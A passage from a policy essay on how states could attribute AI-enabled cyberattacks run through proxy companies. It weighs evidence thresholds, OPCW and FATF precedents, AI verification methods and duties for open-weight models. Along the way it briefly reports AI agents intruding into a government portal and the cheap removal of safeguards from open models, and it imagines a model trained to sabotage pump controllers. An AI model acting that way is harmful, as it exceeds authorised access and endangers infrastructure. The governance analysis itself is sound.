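B set its own thresholds for asking questions, making accusations and imposing sanctions. If the parties had agreed on these thresholds beforehand, A could less easily call B's response arbitrary. Hakmeh and colleagues similarly propose that a group of Western allies and Japan prepare sanctions in advance and agree on what would trigger them. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, the accused state might have to switch off some of its AI computers during the investigation.

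Governments would dislike committing in advance to a published threshold, because A could learn from it how much doubt it needs to create. Suppose B responds only when it is at least 75% sure that A is behind an attack, and A arranges five attacks that each leave B 60% sure. B never responds, even though it should expect A to be behind three of the five. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter this.

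B could also accuse A of a pattern of attacks rather than any single one. If the doubts about each of the five attacks were independent, the chance that A was behind none of them would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But they may well not be independent. If B's suspicions about all five came from the same informant, B would have little more evidence against A than it would for one attack.

### Who decides whether the proof is good enough?

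A and B will disagree about how strong the evidence is. Investigators of chemical weapons in Syria had the same problem, and governments tried several solutions. From 2014, a fact-finding mission of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, established whether anyone had used such weapons. It had no mandate to identify who had used them. In August 2015, the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW mechanism to do that, and Russia, Syria's ally, voted in favour.

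The mechanism found the Syrian government responsible for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group responsible for attacks with mustard gas. In its most important finding, on 26 October 2017, it held the government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that had killed more than 80 people. Two days earlier Russia had vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate. It vetoed two more attempts in November, and the mandate ended that month. Russia complained that investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun. They had stayed away because they considered the trip too dangerous.

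OPCW members then created a replacement within the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify culprits itself, with Russia and China voting against. Its Investigation and Identification Team uses the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". Although Syria refused to cooperate, the team's first four reports attributed five attacks to the Syrian air force, including a 2018 chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma, and one to Islamic State.

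The team had no written order to rely on in its first report, which covered three of these attacks. It reasoned that such attacks would have required orders from senior commanders, and said it could find no other plausible explanation. B wants to make the same kind of inference about A's intelligence service, but it is easier to make about an air force, which doesn't have other customers. In April 2021, four years after those attacks, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights.

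*Stateless Attribution* (Davis et al., 2017), a Microsoft-sponsored study from the American research institute RAND, proposed a global consortium of independent experts that would investigate major cyberattacks and publish its evidence. Governments would be excluded and couldn't veto the findings, but the consortium would have no power to make anyone hand over records. It might have caught the American exaggeration in the QTFY case sooner.

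The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the Group of Seven set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, offers a different model. It reviews whether countries have adequate laws and enforce them, rather than investigating individual crimes, and publicly lists those with serious weaknesses. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that countries on the milder "grey list" lost capital inflows worth 7.6% of GDP on average. A similar list for hacking could include states that don't make hosting firms keep records or don't answer complaints. Hakmeh and colleagues would treat states that harbour proxies on purpose differently from those that lack the means to stop them, and would offer the latter help.

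The FATF decides by consensus, and the United States and China are both members. Neither has ever been on its lists. If A is a great power, listing would therefore put more pressure on C than on A.

The two countries could also begin with a private commission that uses the incident channel they announced in September. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had a Standing Consultative Commission for questions about their arms agreements. When Soviet officials complained that shelters over American missile silos hid what was underneath, the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. The commission could not settle a dispute over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites spotted in 1983. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that the radar violated a treaty.

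| Body | What it could establish about the attack on the utility | How A could frustrate it |
|---|---|---|
| Team like the OPCW's | That the company ran the agent and, by inference, who was behind it | Refuse access, as Syria did |
| RAND's consortium | That the company ran the agent, if B and C share their evidence | Keep its own records secret and call the experts biased |
| List like the FATF's | Nothing about this attack, but whether A and C have adequate laws and enforce them | Block consensus, or pass laws that it doesn't enforce |
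| US–China commission | Whatever A is willing to tell B in private | Stall for years |

An agreement between two countries has no majority to outvote the accused, so it can't copy the OPCW vote. It could copy the division of labour in Syria, where the fact-finding mission had a narrower task and kept working after Russia's vetoes ended the mechanism that named culprits. A and B could appoint a standing panel of outside experts that either country could call in over the other's objection. The panel would report on who ran the agent and who had paid the company, and the two governments would argue about the rest in the commission. If A refused to show the panel its service's accounts, the refusal clause would apply.

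### Could AI verification catch the company?

Researchers have developed detailed proposals for checking AI agreements, but these mostly concern activity on a far larger scale than in the invented case, where the company might need only a few rented machines. Baker and colleagues cover uses of AI that need thousands of specialised chips for months. Their methods include security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes.

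Baker and colleagues acknowledge the gap and accept that even small-scale use of an advanced model may be dangerous. They left small-scale use out partly because checking for it would be intrusive. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about the same computing power as 33 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, so inspectors accounting for tens of chips would also have to track gamers' computers. Small uses would also fall within the margin of error of instruments such as power meters, and they involve too few people for whistleblowers to be a reliable check.

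Two of their methods, security features on chips and taps on data-centre networks, might still reveal small uses of an advanced model. These methods work best if every copy of the model is encrypted and runs only on monitored chips, which nobody can ensure once the weights are published.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assumed that an agreement would also have to cover small data centres, which makes verification harder. They concluded that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious work. They were much less optimistic about AI-enabled weapons. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concentrates on the unauthorised development of AI and leaves its unauthorised use for later research.

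One of Baker and colleagues' suggestions does help with proxies. They would require governments to report any violations they find by companies on their territory, which they can usually spot sooner than foreign inspectors can. A government that reports a company is probably not behind the violation, while one that stays silent may be complicit. B could therefore treat A's silence as evidence of complicity if the company had attacked from A's own data centres. That evidence is weaker if the company rents its servers in C, because A may not have seen anything.

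### Why might Washington and Beijing refuse?

Each government would have to answer for companies it doesn't fully control. If an agreement with a similar duty to answer had been in force when OpenAI's agents intruded into an Australian government portal, Australia could have sent the US government a complaint and expected a reply within 30 days. The US government would have needed the legal power to get the logs from OpenAI, and might have had to pass on embarrassing facts about one of its most valuable companies. China would be in the same position with its own developers. Both governments would gain from answers about the other's companies, but either may think it would lose more by disclosing facts about its own.

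The objection that an accuser would expose its intelligence sources is harder to answer. The parties could let a few trusted experts read intercepted messages in private, but the accused state would then complain, with reason, about secret evidence. Outside scrutiny does benefit the accuser, because it can expose false evidence. In early 2003 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Within about a month, the agency told the Security Council that they were forged.

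Governments could also misuse the right to complain. B might send A fifty complaints before a trade negotiation, or ask for the customer files of a company that competes with one of its own. A quota would discourage this. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, so each had a reason not to waste them. The panel could also publish how many of each country's complaints were unfounded.

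An agreement that grants strong powers may still achieve little if no state uses them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, but Baker and colleagues note that none has ever taken place. A state that demands one risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and may face a similar demand in return.

### Should a state answer for the models its companies publish?

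A developer can't take an open-weight model back. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) emphasises that people can copy the weights indefinitely and train the safeguards away. Licence terms offer little protection, since Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence prohibited. The American committee chairmen estimate that removing the safeguards from a powerful new model by the Chinese company Zhipu would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. The last chance to prevent misuse is therefore before publication. The developer's government may be the only one that can insist on precautions at that stage, which is the best argument for holding that government responsible.

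But if a state had to answer for every later misuse of a model, it would often take the blame for someone else's attack. The LAMEHUG malware used a model from Alibaba, and Ukrainian investigators suspected Russian hackers. Under such a rule, China would have had to answer for an operation against Ukraine that nobody has accused it of running. B would also have to find out which model the intruder used, which the clause on effects had made unnecessary. And when B asked who had paid the company, A could blame the model's publisher instead of answering.

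Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper pointed out in The Wire China in June 2026 that Washington and Beijing both treat open models as important for innovation. Chinese developers publish many of the most popular ones, so China would probably see a broad rule on open models as an attack on its industry. Defenders use them too, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the attack on its own systems.

Publishing a model should therefore not by itself make a state responsible for what strangers do with it. A duty to require testing would be narrower, fairer and easier to check. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release a model openly only after careful testing shows they can manage the risks. An agreement could oblige each state to require such tests for the most capable models and to publish the results. Loke and Casper note that researchers anywhere can download an open-weight model and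 test it themselves, so B could check the results without sending inspectors to A. They also warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. A shared set of tests would make that harder.

The agreement should treat publication more strictly when a state publishes a model for a proxy to use. For example, A's intelligence service could train a model to sabotage a particular type of pump controller, post it online under a false name and tell the company where to find it. The agreement should treat this as supplying the company with a weapon, even though A would say that anyone could have downloaded the model. B would have to prove that A posted the model for that purpose, and it might be best to start with the repository's record of who uploaded it.

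Neither rule would affect models that people already have, so the company could keep using the one it downloaded before the agreement took effect.
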